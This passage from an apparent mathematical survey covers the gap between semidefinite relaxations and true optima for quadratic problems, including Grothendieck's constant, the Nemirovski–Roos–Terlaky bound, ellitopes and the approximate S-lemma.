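for some number c between 0 and π/2. The arcsine then cancels the sine, E[xᵢyⱼ] equals (2c/π)·(uᵢ·vⱼ), and the expected objective is exactly (2c/π)·SDP. A larger c gives a better guarantee, so the question is how large c can be.

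The sine has the series

sin(ct) = ct − c³t³/6 + c⁵t⁵/120 − …

To build u′ᵢ, take the vector of k-fold products of entries of uᵢ for each odd k, multiply it by √(cᵏ/k!), and join all these blocks into one long vector. Build v′ⱼ from vⱼ in the same way, but put a minus sign on the blocks for k = 3, 7, 11 and so on. The inner product of u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ is then the sine series. The squared length of each new vector is the same series without the minus signs,

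c + c³/6 + c⁵/120 + … = sinh c.

It has to equal 1, which gives c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881 and therefore

SDP ≤ π/(2 ln(1 + √2))·OPT ≈ 1.782·OPT.

The new vectors have infinitely many entries, but because there are only m + n vectors, they fit into m + n dimensions. The constant does not depend on m or n.

The proof uses bilinearity to put the minus signs on only one of the two sets of vectors. If the same vectors played both roles, each minus sign would be multiplied by itself and cancel, and the inner products would follow sinh instead of sin.

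The bound also holds under convex constraints on the squared variables, because the rescaling xᵢ = dᵢσᵢ from the previous section still applies. In 1998, Nesterov had proved a weaker constant of about 2.3 for bilinear objectives under such constraints.

### The value of Grothendieck's constant

Krivine conjectured that 1.782 was the exact value. In 2011 Mark Braverman, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor proved that K_G is strictly smaller, but did not say by how much. They projected the vectors to random points in the plane and gave each vector a sign according to which side of the graph of a fifth-degree polynomial its point fell on. Mixing this method with hyperplane rounding gave a slightly better result than hyperplane rounding alone.

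Their rounding belongs to a family called Krivine schemes. Such a scheme replaces the sign of one Gaussian number with two odd functions f and g that turn k Gaussian numbers into a sign. The arcsine then gives way to the function

H(t) = (π/2)·E[f(X)g(Y)],

where X and Y are standard Gaussian vectors whose matching coordinates have correlation t. Krivine's change of vectors now uses the inverse function of H. If γ is the largest number at which the power series of that inverse, with all its coefficients made positive, is at most 1, then K_G ≤ π/(2γ). For the hyperplane, H is the arcsine and γ = ln(1 + √2). Naor and Oded Regev later proved that mixtures of Krivine schemes come arbitrarily close to K_G as k grows.

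In August 2026 Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved

6π/11 ≤ K_G ≤ π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) − 10⁻⁴,

which puts the constant between 1.7135 and 1.7822. The best earlier lower bound was essentially 1.6769, which Davie and Reeds had found independently decades before by constructing matrices with a large gap. Saha and colleagues proved a limit on all Krivine schemes instead, and by Naor and Regev's theorem any such limit is a lower bound on K_G.

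An ideal scheme would have H(t) = t, which would leave nothing to correct. Writing H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + …, Saha and colleagues showed that every scheme satisfies

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

The arcsine, with b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6, meets this with equality. The series condition on γ starts with the term γ/b₁, so γ cannot exceed b₁. If b₁ is at most 11/12, then so is γ. If b₁ is larger, the inequality forces b₃ to be positive, and the cubic term of the inverse series keeps γ below 11/12. Hence K_G ≥ π/(2·11/12) = 6π/11. The proof does not construct a matrix with this gap, and *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026), the companion paper on the method, calls it the first lower bound on K_G obtained without one.

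For the upper bound, they used schemes with a growing number of Gaussian variables. By the central limit theorem, a normalized sum of many cubic polynomials in these variables behaves like one new Gaussian variable, whose correlation is t³ instead of t. This gave them more freedom in choosing H, and a scheme with cubic and quintic terms lowered Krivine's bound by 3.47·10⁻⁴. They found both results together with an AI research system they had built for long projects, and verified the numerical inequalities with interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error.

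Two papers from October 2026 narrowed the range further. Heilman and colleagues proved 1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799 by alternately searching for hard instances and rounding schemes. The best sign solutions of a hard instance are good candidates for f and g, and a better collection of such functions can be used to make the instance harder. Their search suggests a value near 1.779, but they could not certify the instances behind that estimate. Peng (2026) gave a computer-assisted proof of K_G < 1.77987164 in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, using a function of five Gaussian variables that Ren had introduced. These results improve Krivine's upper bound on SDP/OPT by only about 0.1 percent.

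### Indefinite objectives

Now let every pair of variables interact:

maximize Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over signs x₁, …, xₙ, where A is symmetric and Aᵢᵢ = 0.

Such objectives appear in correlation clustering, where pairs of items have been judged similar or dissimilar and the task is to divide the items into two groups in a way that agrees with as many judgements as possible. Similar pairs have positive coefficients and dissimilar pairs negative ones. Charikar and Wirth (2004), in *Maximizing quadratic programs*, proved that the ratio for this class is at most a constant times ln n. Nesterov, Alexandre Megretski, and (jointly) Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky had obtained the same order of growth earlier.

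The diagonal entries must be nonnegative for any ratio to exist. Negative diagonal entries amount to subtracting a constant, which can bring OPT down to zero while SDP stays positive. For example, the triangle objective 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² has OPT = 0 and SDP = 1. *Quadratic Forms on Graphs* (Alon, Makarychev and colleagues, 2004) gives a variant in which OPT is negative while SDP is positive.

With a zero diagonal, the objective averages 0 over random signs, so OPT cannot be negative. The objective is also linear in each variable separately, so rounding only needs to produce a point in the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. We can then change its coordinates to signs one at a time without lowering the objective.

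### Truncation and its error

The hyperplane method rounds every Gaussian number ξᵢ to its sign, however small the number is, and so distorts all the correlations. A gentler method keeps most of them intact. Draw ξ with covariance X as before and choose a level T. Replace ξᵢ by T if it is above T and by −T if it is below −T, and call the result τᵢ. The vector τ/T lies in the box, so E[τᵀAτ] ≤ T²·OPT. Since E[ξᵀAξ] = SDP,

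SDP ≤ T²·OPT + D, where D = E[ξᵀAξ] − E[τᵀAτ]

is the truncation error. A low T keeps the factor T² small but cuts off more of the Gaussian.

Only the rare values beyond ±T contribute to D. Let δ be the root mean square of the part cut off, ξᵢ − τᵢ. It shrinks roughly like e^(−T²/4). The bound on D involves both SDP and SDP⁻, the relaxation's maximum for −A, because truncation can change the correlations in whatever direction lowers the objective most. SDP⁻ can be much larger than SDP. For example, if all off-diagonal entries of A are −1, then SDP = n and SDP⁻ = n(n − 1). If D were at most a fixed multiple of δ·SDP, a fixed T would work for every n, and the ratio would be constant.

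SDP⁻ is never more than n − 1 times as large as SDP. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the optimal unit vectors for −A, and let s₁, …, sₙ be unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex, so that sᵢ·sⱼ = −1/(n − 1) for i ≠ j. For each i, the products of every entry of vᵢ with every entry of sᵢ form a new unit vector. The inner product of the i-th and j-th new vectors is (vᵢ·vⱼ)(sᵢ·sⱼ) = −(vᵢ·vⱼ)/(n − 1), so the new vectors give A the value SDP⁻/(n − 1), which cannot exceed SDP.

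To bound D, write it as Σ AᵢⱼE[(ξᵢ + τᵢ)(ξⱼ − τⱼ)] and split the product into a difference of two quadratic forms. SDP controls the first of these forms and SDP⁻ the second, and together they give

D ≤ 2nδ·SDP.

Keeping D below half of SDP requires δ to be below 1/(4n), and then SDP ≤ 2T²·OPT. Because δ shrinks like e^(−T²/4), T² has to be about 4 ln n, so the bound on SDP/OPT grows logarithmically with n. For n = 10,000, the best T is about 6.2, which makes D about a tenth of SDP and gives SDP ≤ 43·OPT.

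Alon and colleagues avoid the truncation error by using a random rotation, an argument they take from Boris Kashin and Stanisław Szarek. For n = 10,000, the relaxation has optimal vectors in 140 dimensions. After the vectors are all rotated together at random and multiplied by √140, each of the 140 coordinates assigns one number to every variable, and the objective averaged over the coordinates is exactly SDP. Each of these 1.4 million numbers exceeds 5 in absolute value with probability below 6·10⁻⁷, so the expected count of numbers that large is below 1, and some rotation has none. For that rotation, dividing every number by 5 puts all 140 assignments in the box and divides the average objective by 25. At least one assignment therefore reaches SDP/25, which gives SDP ≤ 25·OPT.

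Nesterov's version of the logarithmic bound measures the error against the range of the objective and also allows linear equations with zero on the right-hand side. For an indefinite form over the box, the error is at most 1 − 1/(e ln n) of the range. For n = 10,000 this bound is 96 percent of the range, so the guarantee is weak.

### Colours instead of variables

The number n entered the truncation argument only through the simplex. Suppose the graph with an edge wherever Aᵢⱼ is not zero can be coloured with k colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. Then a simplex with k corners, one per colour, can replace the original, and D is at most 2kδ·SDP. The ratio is therefore of order ln k, regardless of the number of variables. Alon and colleagues prove this with a smaller quantity in place of k, Lovász's theta function of the complementary graph.

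Bilinear objectives are the case k = 2, with one colour for the xᵢ and another for the yⱼ, which explains why their ratio is constant. Khot and Naor report an extension of Krivine's bound that gives 3.26 for three colours. For planar graphs whose shortest cycle has g edges, the worst ratio is exactly g·cos(π/g)/(g − 2), which is 1.5 for g = 3 and √2 for g = 4. The triangle from the first section reaches 1.5 once the constant 3/2 is removed from its objective, and the two-by-two example above, whose graph is a ring of four nodes, reaches √2.

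### Instances with a logarithmic gap

Alon and colleagues proved that the logarithm is necessary for graphs in which every pair of nodes has an edge. By duality, the ratio is at most K for every A exactly when, for any unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ, there are random numbers zᵢ = ±√K with E[zᵢzⱼ] = uᵢ·uⱼ for all i ≠ j. They then chose vectors that require a large K.

On the sphere in d dimensions, we can choose at most 3ᵈ points uᵢ so that every direction is within 60 degrees of one of them. The equation does not hold for i = j, because zᵢ² is always K, but the argument is simplest if we first assume that it does. Then z is a linear function of the point, zᵢ = h·uᵢ, for a random vector h whose squared length averages d. In some outcome h has length at least √d, and a point within 60 degrees of it receives a value of at least √d/2, so √K is at least √d/2. To avoid assuming the equation for i = j,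 Alon and colleagues used 6ᵈ copies of every point and averaged z over the copies, which brings the mean square close to 1. The instance has 18ᵈ variables, so d is proportional to ln n, and K grows at least as fast as ln n. But the proof's constants are so small that the lower bound for n = 10,000 is far below 1. The theorem therefore describes the growth for large n and does not show that a ratio near 25 occurs at this size.

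The duality argument shows that a bad matrix exists without giving one. Khot and O'Donnell (2009), in *SDP gaps and UGC-hardness for Max-Cut-Gain*, built nearly explicit ones from random Gaussian points p in high dimension. A solution assigns a number f(p) between −1 and 1 to each point, and the objective is

|average of f(p)·p|² − (1 − ε)·(average of f(p)²).

The relaxation can assign the unit vector p/|p| to each point p, which gives a value of about ε. When f assigns numbers instead of vectors, the objective is ε times the mean square of the linear part of f, minus (1 − ε) times the mean square of the rest. A good f therefore has to be almost linear. But a linear function of a Gaussian point is unbounded, so one has to cut it off at some level T and divide by T. The part removed is small enough only if T² is of order ln(1/ε), and dividing by T then shrinks the value to about ε/ln(1/ε).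 This is the same trade-off as in the upper bound. The number of points, n, is a fixed power of 1/ε, so the ratio of the relaxation's value to the true optimum grows like ln n. The diagonal entries are not zero, but replacing each variable with many copies removes them and barely changes either value.

Khot and O'Donnell used the same idea for Max-Cut. Their graphs have total edge weight 1 and an SDP value of at least ½ + ε, but no cut exceeds ½ by more than a constant times ε/ln(1/ε). The ratio for Max-Cut itself is close to 1. Random signs reach ½ on average, and subtracting this value gives an objective with a zero diagonal and a ratio of order ln(1/ε).

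For 10,000 sign variables, the guarantees are as follows.

| Objective | Upper bound on SDP/OPT | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, nonnegative weights | 1.138 | none |
| Zero diagonal, planar graph | 1.5 | none |
| Positive semidefinite form | 1.571 | none |
| Bilinear form | 1.780 | none |
| Zero diagonal, three-colourable graph | 3.26 | none |
| Zero diagonal, any graph | 25 | ln n |
| Negative diagonal entries allowed | no finite bound | – |

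## Many ellipsoid constraints: the Nemirovski–Roos–Terlaky bound

The constraints so far have limited the squares of single variables. In many problems each constraint mixes all the variables, for example when a transmitter must keep its signal below some limit at each of m places. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, studied the problem

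maximize xᵀAx subject to xᵀAᵢx ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, m,

where A is any symmetric matrix, possibly indefinite, and the Aᵢ are positive semidefinite. Each constraint confines x to an ellipsoid centred at the origin, or to a cylinder if Aᵢ ignores some directions. The sum of the Aᵢ must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, which keeps the feasible set bounded. Under these conditions

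SDP ≤ 2 ln(2mμ)·OPT,

where μ is the smaller of m and the largest rank of any Aᵢ. The number of variables does not appear at all. Luo, Sidiropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Approximation Bounds for Quadratic Optimization with Homogeneous Quadratic Constraints*, quote the theorem in this form. The 1999 abstract gives the simpler 2 ln(2m²), which follows because μ is at most m. Nesterov had already proved a similar bound for constraints of rank one.

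The box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 is a special case with n constraints of rank one. For 10,000 sign variables and an objective with zeros on the diagonal, the theorem gives a ratio of 2 ln 20,000 ≈ 19.8, compared with 25 from the random rotation in the previous section.

### Random signs in rotated coordinates

Let X = BBᵀ be an optimal matrix of the relaxation, where B has r columns and r is the rank of X. The matrix BᵀAB is symmetric, so some rotation U makes Λ = UᵀBᵀABU diagonal. The diagonal entries λ₁, …, λᵣ add up to Tr(BᵀAB) = Tr(AX) = SDP.

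Now draw r independent random signs ζ₁, …, ζᵣ and set ξ = BUζ. The objective at ξ is

ξᵀAξ = ζᵀΛζ = λ₁ζ₁² + … + λᵣζᵣ² = λ₁ + … + λᵣ = SDP,

because the square of a sign is 1. All 2ʳ choices of signs give exactly this value. A Gaussian vector with covariance X would reach SDP only on average, and the draws with a high objective might be the very ones that violate the constraints most.

The constraints do depend on the signs. We have ξᵀAᵢξ = ζᵀSᵢζ with Sᵢ = UᵀBᵀAᵢBU, which is positive semidefinite and has trace Tr(AᵢX) ≤ 1. Let σⱼ be the nonzero eigenvalues of Sᵢ and fⱼ the matching unit eigenvectors. Then

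ζᵀSᵢζ = Σ σⱼ(fⱼᵀζ)².

The σⱼ are positive and add up to at most 1, so the sum can exceed a number α only if (fⱼᵀζ)² exceeds α for some j. Each fⱼᵀζ is a sum of independent terms with random signs, and the squares of the terms add up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability that |fⱼᵀζ| exceeds √α by 2e^(−α/2). The number of eigenvectors is at most the rank of Aᵢ and at most r. As with sign constraints, we can choose X so that r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m, which makes r at most m. Constraint i therefore exceeds α with probability at most 2μe^(−α/2).

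Adding these probabilities over the m constraints shows that the chance of any ξᵀAᵢξ exceeding α is at most 2mμe^(−α/2), which is less than 1 when α > 2 ln(2mμ). Some choice of signs then satisfies ξᵀAᵢξ ≤ α for every i, and the objective still equals SDP. The vector x = ξ/√α is therefore feasible with objective value SDP/α, so SDP ≤ α·OPT for every such α, which proves the theorem. For α = 2 ln(4mμ), each random draw succeeds with probability at least one half, so a few draws are usually enough to find such an x.

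The logarithm comes from the union bound, which adds up the m probabilities. The tail of ζᵀSᵢζ falls exponentially, so multiplying the number of constraints by ten raises α by only 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6 if their ranks stay the same.

The tail bound requires every Aᵢ to be positive semidefinite. An indefinite Sᵢ can have trace 1 and eigenvalues of 1,000 and −999, so ζᵀSᵢζ can be far from 1. The slope inequalities for neurons are indefinite, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

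The last step, dividing by √α, works only for constraints of the form "≤ 1". It would turn the equation xᵢ² = 1 into xᵢ² = 1/α, and it could push a vector below a lower limit. It also requires an objective with no linear terms, since those would shrink by a factor of √α instead of α.

Xu, Hong and Luo (2013), in *Semidefinite Approximation for Mixed Binary Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, studied a problem with less room to rescale. At least Q of the M constraints must satisfy a tighter limit ε < 1, and the optimizer chooses which ones. For the objective ‖x‖², they proved that the ratio is at most of order ln(M)/ε. The reason is that one can round as if all the limits were 1 and then multiply x by √ε, which satisfies every limit whichever constraints are chosen. When ε = 0, this leaves only x = 0, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

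### The bound in numbers

For small m, an elementary argument gives a better bound than the logarithmic one. Summing the m constraints gives the single constraint xᵀ(A₁ + … + Aₘ)x ≤ m. Every X that satisfies the original constraints in the relaxation also satisfies the summed one, so replacing them with it cannot lower the relaxation's value. The relaxation with a single constraint is exact by the S-lemma, so some vector x satisfying that constraint has an objective value of at least SDP. Dividing x by √m makes the sum at most 1. Since the terms of the sum are nonnegative, each is also at most 1, so x/√m satisfies the original constraints. Its objective value is at least SDP/m, which gives SDP ≤ m·OPT.

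*Further Results on Approximating Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization by Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* (2001) obtains the factor m differently, by splitting X into suitable rank-one pieces, and compares it with a logarithmic bound of 2 ln(2(m + 1)²), which is larger for m ≤ 11. The same method works for ellipsoids with different centres, as long as the origin lies inside all of them. The ratio is then (√m + γ)²/(1 − γ)², where γ is 0 if the origin is the centre of every ellipsoid and approaches 1 as the origin approaches the boundary of one of them. For four ellipsoids, the ratio is 4 when γ = 0 and 25 when γ = ½.

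With a common centre, the rank of X gives a better bound than m. If X has rank r, it is a sum of r pieces ppᵀ. Because the Aᵢ are positive semidefinite, each piece satisfies every constraint, and some piece has an objective value of at least SDP/r. So SDP ≤ r·OPT, and r is less than √(2m). With one or two constraints, r is 1 and the relaxation is exact.

| Constraints m | Bound from the rank, r | Constraints of rank one, 2 ln(2m) | Constraints of any rank, 2 ln(2m²) |
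|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 15.2 | 29.0 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 19.8 | 38.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 29.0 | 56.6 |

For rank-one constraints, the logarithm overtakes the rank bound when there are about 50. Even so, a factor of 19.8 is a weak guarantee for most practical purposes.

The constant depends a good deal on the proof keeping the objective value exact. Luo and colleagues give a shorter proof with Gaussian rounding for the objective ‖x‖². A Gaussian draw may fall well short of the average, so they allow the objective to drop to a hundredth of SDP. Their ratio for 10,000 rank-one constraints is 200 ln 500,000, or about 2,600.

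### A net of points on the sphere

Nemirovski and colleagues also proved that the bound has the right order of growth in m. According to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, the ratio can grow like ln m even when every constraint has rank one.

Choose unit vectors u in n dimensions one after another, each more than ½ away from all earlier ones, until no further choice is possible. Every unit vector then lies within ½ of a chosen one, and such a set is called a half-net. Balls of radius ¼ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 5/4, so there are at most 5ⁿ points. Now

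maximize ‖x‖² subject to (uᵀx)² ≤ 1 for every u in the half-net.

The identity matrix satisfies the relaxed constraints, since uᵀIu = 1 for every unit vector u, and its trace is n, so SDP ≥ n. For any nonzero real vector x, the net contains a point u within ½ of x/‖x‖, so uᵀx ≥ ‖x‖ − ½‖x‖ = ½‖x‖. The constraint for this u then gives ‖x‖ ≤ 2, so OPT ≤ 4.

The random vector corresponding to X = I has length about √n and is equally likely to point in any direction, so its mean square along each u is 1. But any single vector of that length violates the constraint for some u near its own direction by a factor of order n.

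The ratio in this example is at least n/4. The number of constraints m is at most 5ⁿ, so n is at least ln m/ln 5 and the ratio is at least 0.155 ln m. The constant can be improved because two unit vectors at distance ½ or less have an inner product of at least 7/8. This gives OPT ≤ 64/49 ≈ 1.31 and a ratio of at least 0.476 ln m.

The number of constraints in the construction grows exponentially with the dimension. In 20 dimensions the ratio is at least 15.3, but the bound on the size of the net is almost 10¹⁴. With 10,000 constraints the construction reaches only 5 dimensions and guarantees a ratio of 3.8, compared with the upper bound of 19.8. The theorem implies that any example with a ratio of R needs at least ½e^(R/2) rank-one constraints, which is about 11,000 for R = 20.

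Sparser nets come closer to the upper bound. A net with a point within an angle θ of every direction needs about (1/sin θ)ⁿ points, up to a factor polynomial in n. The same argument gives OPT ≤ 1/cos²θ and a ratio of at least n cos²θ. If θ approaches 90° slowly enough as n grows, ln m is close to ½n cos²θ, so the ratio is close to 2 ln m. Therefore, even the constant 2 in the theorem is the best possible for rank-one constraints and very large m.

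### Ellitopes

In their lecture notes, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski extend the theorem from intersections of ellipsoids to a larger family of convex sets, which they call ellitopes. A basic ellitope consists of all x for which some vector t in a given set T satisfies

xᵀSₖx ≤ tₖ for k = 1, …, K.

The Sₖ are positive semidefinite with a positive definite sum. T is a closed, bounded, convex set of nonnegative vectors with nonempty interior, and whenever it contains t, it also contains every nonnegative vector with smaller entries. A general ellitope is the image of a basic ellitope under a linear map.

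If T is the set of all vectors with entries between 0 and 1, the ellitope is an intersection of K ellipsoids. The set |x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ ≤ 1 with p ≥ 2 is also an ellitope, where the quadratic forms are the squares xₖ² and T is the set of nonnegative vectors t with t₁^(p/2) + … + tₙ^(p/2) ≤ 1. Intersections, products, sums and linear images of ellitopes are ellitopes, but the convex hull of the union of two ellitopes need not be one.

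The relaxation maximizes Tr(AX) over X and t ∈ T, subject to Tr(SₖX) ≤ tₖ. Its ratio is at most 3 ln(√3·K), whatever the ranks of the Sₖ. The rounding is the same as before, except that it compares each form with tₖ from the relaxation's optimal t instead of with 1.

The rank drops out because a different estimate replaces the separate treatment of each eigenvector. If Q is positive semidefinite with trace at most 1, then

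E[exp(ζᵀQζ/3)] ≤ √3.

To prove this, we use the fact that the left side is a convex function of the eigenvalues of Q, so it is largest when one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. It is therefore enough to consider Q = ffᵀ for a unit vector f. Let g be a standard Gaussian variable independent of the signs. For any s, exp(s²/3) is the average of exp(√(2/3)·g·s) over g. We set s = fᵀζ and average over the signs first, which gives the product of the factors cosh(√(2/3)·g·fⱼ). Each factor is at most exp(g²fⱼ²/3), so the product is at most exp(g²/3), whose average over g is √3. Therefore ζᵀQζ exceeds α with probability at most √3·e^(−α/3), and summing this bound over the K forms gives the ratio.

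For K = 10,000 ellipsoids the ratio is 29.3, compared with 38.2 from the formula 2 ln(2m²). The constant 1/3 was a convenient choice, but any c below ½ works the same way and gives the ratio (1/c)·ln(K/√(1 − 2c)). At c = 0.48 this is about 22.5. The bound for rank-one constraints is 19.8, so rank makes little difference to the bound.

Bilinear objectives allow a further improvement. Suppose we maximize vᵀMx, where x lies in an ellitope with K forms and v in another with L forms. Problems of this kind include many matrix norms, such as the largest length that Mx can have in one norm when x has length at most 1 in another. We can rescale the two vectors separately, x by a factor that depends only on K and v by one that depends only on L. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski obtain the ratio

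3·√(ln(4K)·ln(4L)).

If v lies in a single ellipsoid and x in an intersection of 10,000, the bound is 11.5. They add that a logarithm is unavoidable for such pairs of ellitopes in general. If all the forms are squares of single variables, Krivine's constant of 1.782 applies instead.

The theorem also extends to spectratopes, which are defined by bounding the squares of matrices that depend linearly on x, rather than bounding quadratic forms. One example is the set of all matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1.

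### Lower limits

The guarantee is much weaker when the constraints push x away from the origin. Luo and colleagues considered the problem

minimize ‖x‖² subject to xᵀAₖx ≥ 1 for k = 1, …, m,

again with positive semidefinite Aₖ. It arises when a radio station with n antennas sends the same message to m receivers. The vector x describes how strongly each antenna transmits and with what phase, ‖x‖² is the total power, and each constraint requires a strong enough signal at one receiver. Because of the phases, the entries of x are complex numbers in this application.

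The relaxation of a minimization problem gives a lower bound, so the ratio to study is now OPT/SDP. Luo and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most 27m²/π for real x and at most 8m for complex x. The relaxation is exact for up to two constraints in the real case and up to three in the complex case.

To round X, they draw a Gaussian vector ξ with covariance X and scale it until the smallest of the forms ξᵀAₖξ reaches 1. The risk is now that one of the forms is very small, so that ξ has to be stretched a lot. For a constraint of rank one, the form is the square of a single Gaussian number, and the square of a standard Gaussian falls below γ with probability about 0.8√γ. This probability shrinks only as √γ, whereas the probability of an unusually large value falls exponentially. To keep the sum of m such probabilities below 1, γ has to be of order 1/m², and the stretching then multiplies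 ‖ξ‖² by a number of order m². In the proof γ is π/(9m²). Some form falls below γ with probability at most √π/3 ≈ 0.59, and ‖ξ‖² exceeds 3·SDP with probability at most 1/3. With probability at least 0.07 neither happens, which gives a ratio of 27m²/π.

A complex Gaussian number is close to zero only if its real and imaginary parts are both small. The probability that its squared magnitude falls below γ is therefore at most γ, compared with about √γ for a real Gaussian, so the ratio grows like m instead of m².

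Luo and colleagues show that m² is the right order with an example in the plane. Let h₁, …, hₘ be unit vectors at angles π/m, 2π/m, …, π, and require (hₖᵀx)² ≥ 1 for each of them. The identity matrix is optimal for the relaxation, so SDP = 2. But every direction is within an angle of π/(2m) of perpendicular to some hₖ, so x has to be very long to satisfy that constraint. Therefore OPT = 1/sin²(π/(2m)), and the ratio OPT/SDP is about 2m²/π², or 0.2m².

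Maximizing ‖x‖² with the same vectors and upper limits (hₖᵀx)² ≤ 1 also gives SDP = 2. The feasible set is a regular polygon with 2m sides around the unit circle, so OPT = 1/cos²(π/(2m)). For m = 3, the polygon is a hexagon, and the ratio is 1.5 with upper limits and 2 with lower limits. For m = 100, the ratio is just under 2 with upper limits and about 2,027 with lower limits.

In the complex case, the corresponding example of Luo and colleagues has a ratio of at least 0.0097m. This lower bound again grows linearly in m, like the upper bound of 8m, but it is about 800 times smaller.

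These are worst cases, and the relaxation is much tighter for some classes of problems. If every constraint has the form |hₖᵀx|² ≥ 1 and the entries of all the hₖ are real and nonnegative, the relaxation is exact for any m. Setting xᵢ = √Xᵢᵢ leaves the power unchanged, and because |Xᵢⱼ| ≤ √(XᵢᵢXⱼⱼ), every received signal is at least as strong as in the relaxation. More generally, if the phases of the entries in each hₖ lie within an angle φ < 45° of a common value, the ratio is at most 1/cos(2φ), which is 2 for φ = 30°.

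If the station may choose which receivers to serve, the known guarantee is weaker. When it must serve at least Q of M receivers, Xu and colleagues bound the ratio in the real case by a constant multiple of Q²(M − Q + 1). This bound is of order M² when Q = M but of order M³ when Q = M/2.

*Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2008) reports that the ratios for lower limits were typically close to 1 in the 2006 paper's simulations. It also proves that the growth rates, ln m for upper limits and m² or m for lower limits, still hold if one of the constraint matrices is indefinite.

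## Indefinite constraints: a logarithmic bound for one, no bound for several

An indefinite constraint xᵀA₀x ≤ 1 can have a feasible set that is neither convex nor bounded. For example, x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1 describes the region between the two branches of a hyperbola. This region contains (2, 2) and (2, −2) but not their midpoint (2, 0), and extends to infinity along the x₂ axis. If all the other constraint matrices are positive semidefinite, the ratio SDP/OPT still grows only like the logarithm of their number. With two or more indefinite constraints, no finite ratio holds for every instance.

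Without convexity, the only step of the previous section's proof that fails is the tail estimate. A feasible vector still stays feasible when shrunk towards the origin. After rounding with random signs ζ, the constraint reads ζᵀS₀ζ ≤ 1, where S₀ has trace at most 1. Suppose S₀ is the 2×2 matrix with ½ on the diagonal and 1,000 off it. The form is then 2,001 for half of the sign choices and −1,999 for the other half. Shrinking ζ enough to make every choice feasible would divide the objective by 2,001, but the choices that give −1,999 are already feasible without shrinking.

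### One indefinite constraint

Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, therefore looked for signs that satisfy the indefinite constraint as it stands. The square of a sign is 1, so

ζᵀS₀ζ = Tr S₀ + 2Ψ, where Ψ = Σ wᵢⱼζᵢζⱼ

runs over the pairs i < j and the wᵢⱼ are the off-diagonal entries of S₀. Since Tr S₀ ≤ 1, the constraint holds whenever Ψ ≤ 0. Suppose this happens with probability at least p, whatever the wᵢⱼ are. By the union bound, the chance that any of the m definite constraints exceeds α is at most 2mμe^(−α/2), where μ is again the smaller of m and the largest rank of a definite matrix. If this chance is below p, some choice of signs gives Ψ ≤ 0 and keeps every definite form below α, while the objective still equals SDP exactly. Dividing the vector by √α makes it feasible, so

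SDP ≤ 2 ln(2mμ/p)·OPT.

The theorem also requires that some combination of the constraint matrices with nonnegative coefficients be positive definite, which keeps SDP finite.

Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that p is more than 1/(8n²) for n variables, which gives the ratio 2 ln(16n²mμ). They named this result the approximate S-lemma. (They wrote the sum of the ranks of the definite matrices in place of mμ.) The ratio depends on n because they bounded the third moment of Ψ using Σ|wᵢⱼ|, which can be about n/√2 times the square root of Σwᵢⱼ². They conjectured that p = ¼ works for every n. Simai He and colleagues proved that a smaller constant, 1/87, does, which gives the ratio 2 ln(174mμ) and removes the dependence on n.

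### How often a random-sign form is negative

The average of Ψ is zero, so Ψ cannot always be positive. It could still be positive nearly all the time if its rare negative values were enormous, and a bound on the fourth moment excludes this. Scale the wᵢⱼ so that E[Ψ²] = 1, and let τ be an upper bound on E[Ψ⁴]. The positive and negative parts of Ψ have the same average, s. Let u be the mean square of the negative part, so that 1 − u is the mean square of the positive part. Hölder's inequality gives E[Y²]³ ≤ E[Y⁴]·E[Y]² for any nonnegative Y. Adding this inequality for the two parts gives

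u³ + (1 − u)³ ≤ τs².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s² is at most u times the probability that Ψ is negative. Hence

P(Ψ < 0) ≥ (u³ + (1 − u)³)/(τu) = (1/u + 3u − 3)/τ ≥ (2√3 − 3)/τ ≈ 0.464/τ,

where the last bound is the minimum over u, at u = 1/√3.

He and colleagues expanded Ψ⁴ term by term and obtained τ = 39, which leads to 1/87. A year later, Veraar (2008), in *A note on optimal probability lower bounds for centered random variables*, lowered τ to 15. Replacing the signs with standard Gaussian variables γᵢ does not change the variance and cannot lower the fourth moment. A rotation turns Ψ into ½Σλᵢ(γᵢ² − 1), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of the wᵢⱼ. The variance of this sum is ½Σλᵢ², and its fourth moment is at most 15 times the square of the variance. This allows p = 0.0309, which reduces 174 to 65.

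The number 15 cannot be improved, since Ψ approaches it as n grows when all the wᵢⱼ are equal. Veraar doubted that moment arguments would ever reach the conjectured ¼. No value above ¼ is possible, because −(ζ₁ζ₂ + ζ₁ζ₃ + ζ₂ζ₃) is negative only when all three signs agree, which happens with probability ¼.

The table gives the resulting ratios for a problem in 1,000 variables with 10,000 definite constraints of rank one and a single indefinite constraint. Without the indefinite constraint, the bound is 19.8.

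| Probability p | Ratio | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(8n²), Ben-Tal and colleagues | 2 ln(16n²mμ) | 51.6 |
| 1/87, He and colleagues | 2 ln(174mμ) | 28.7 |
| 0.0309, Veraar | 2 ln(65mμ) | 26.8 |
| ¼, conjectured | 2 ln(8mμ) | 22.6 |

### Consequences for the S-procedure

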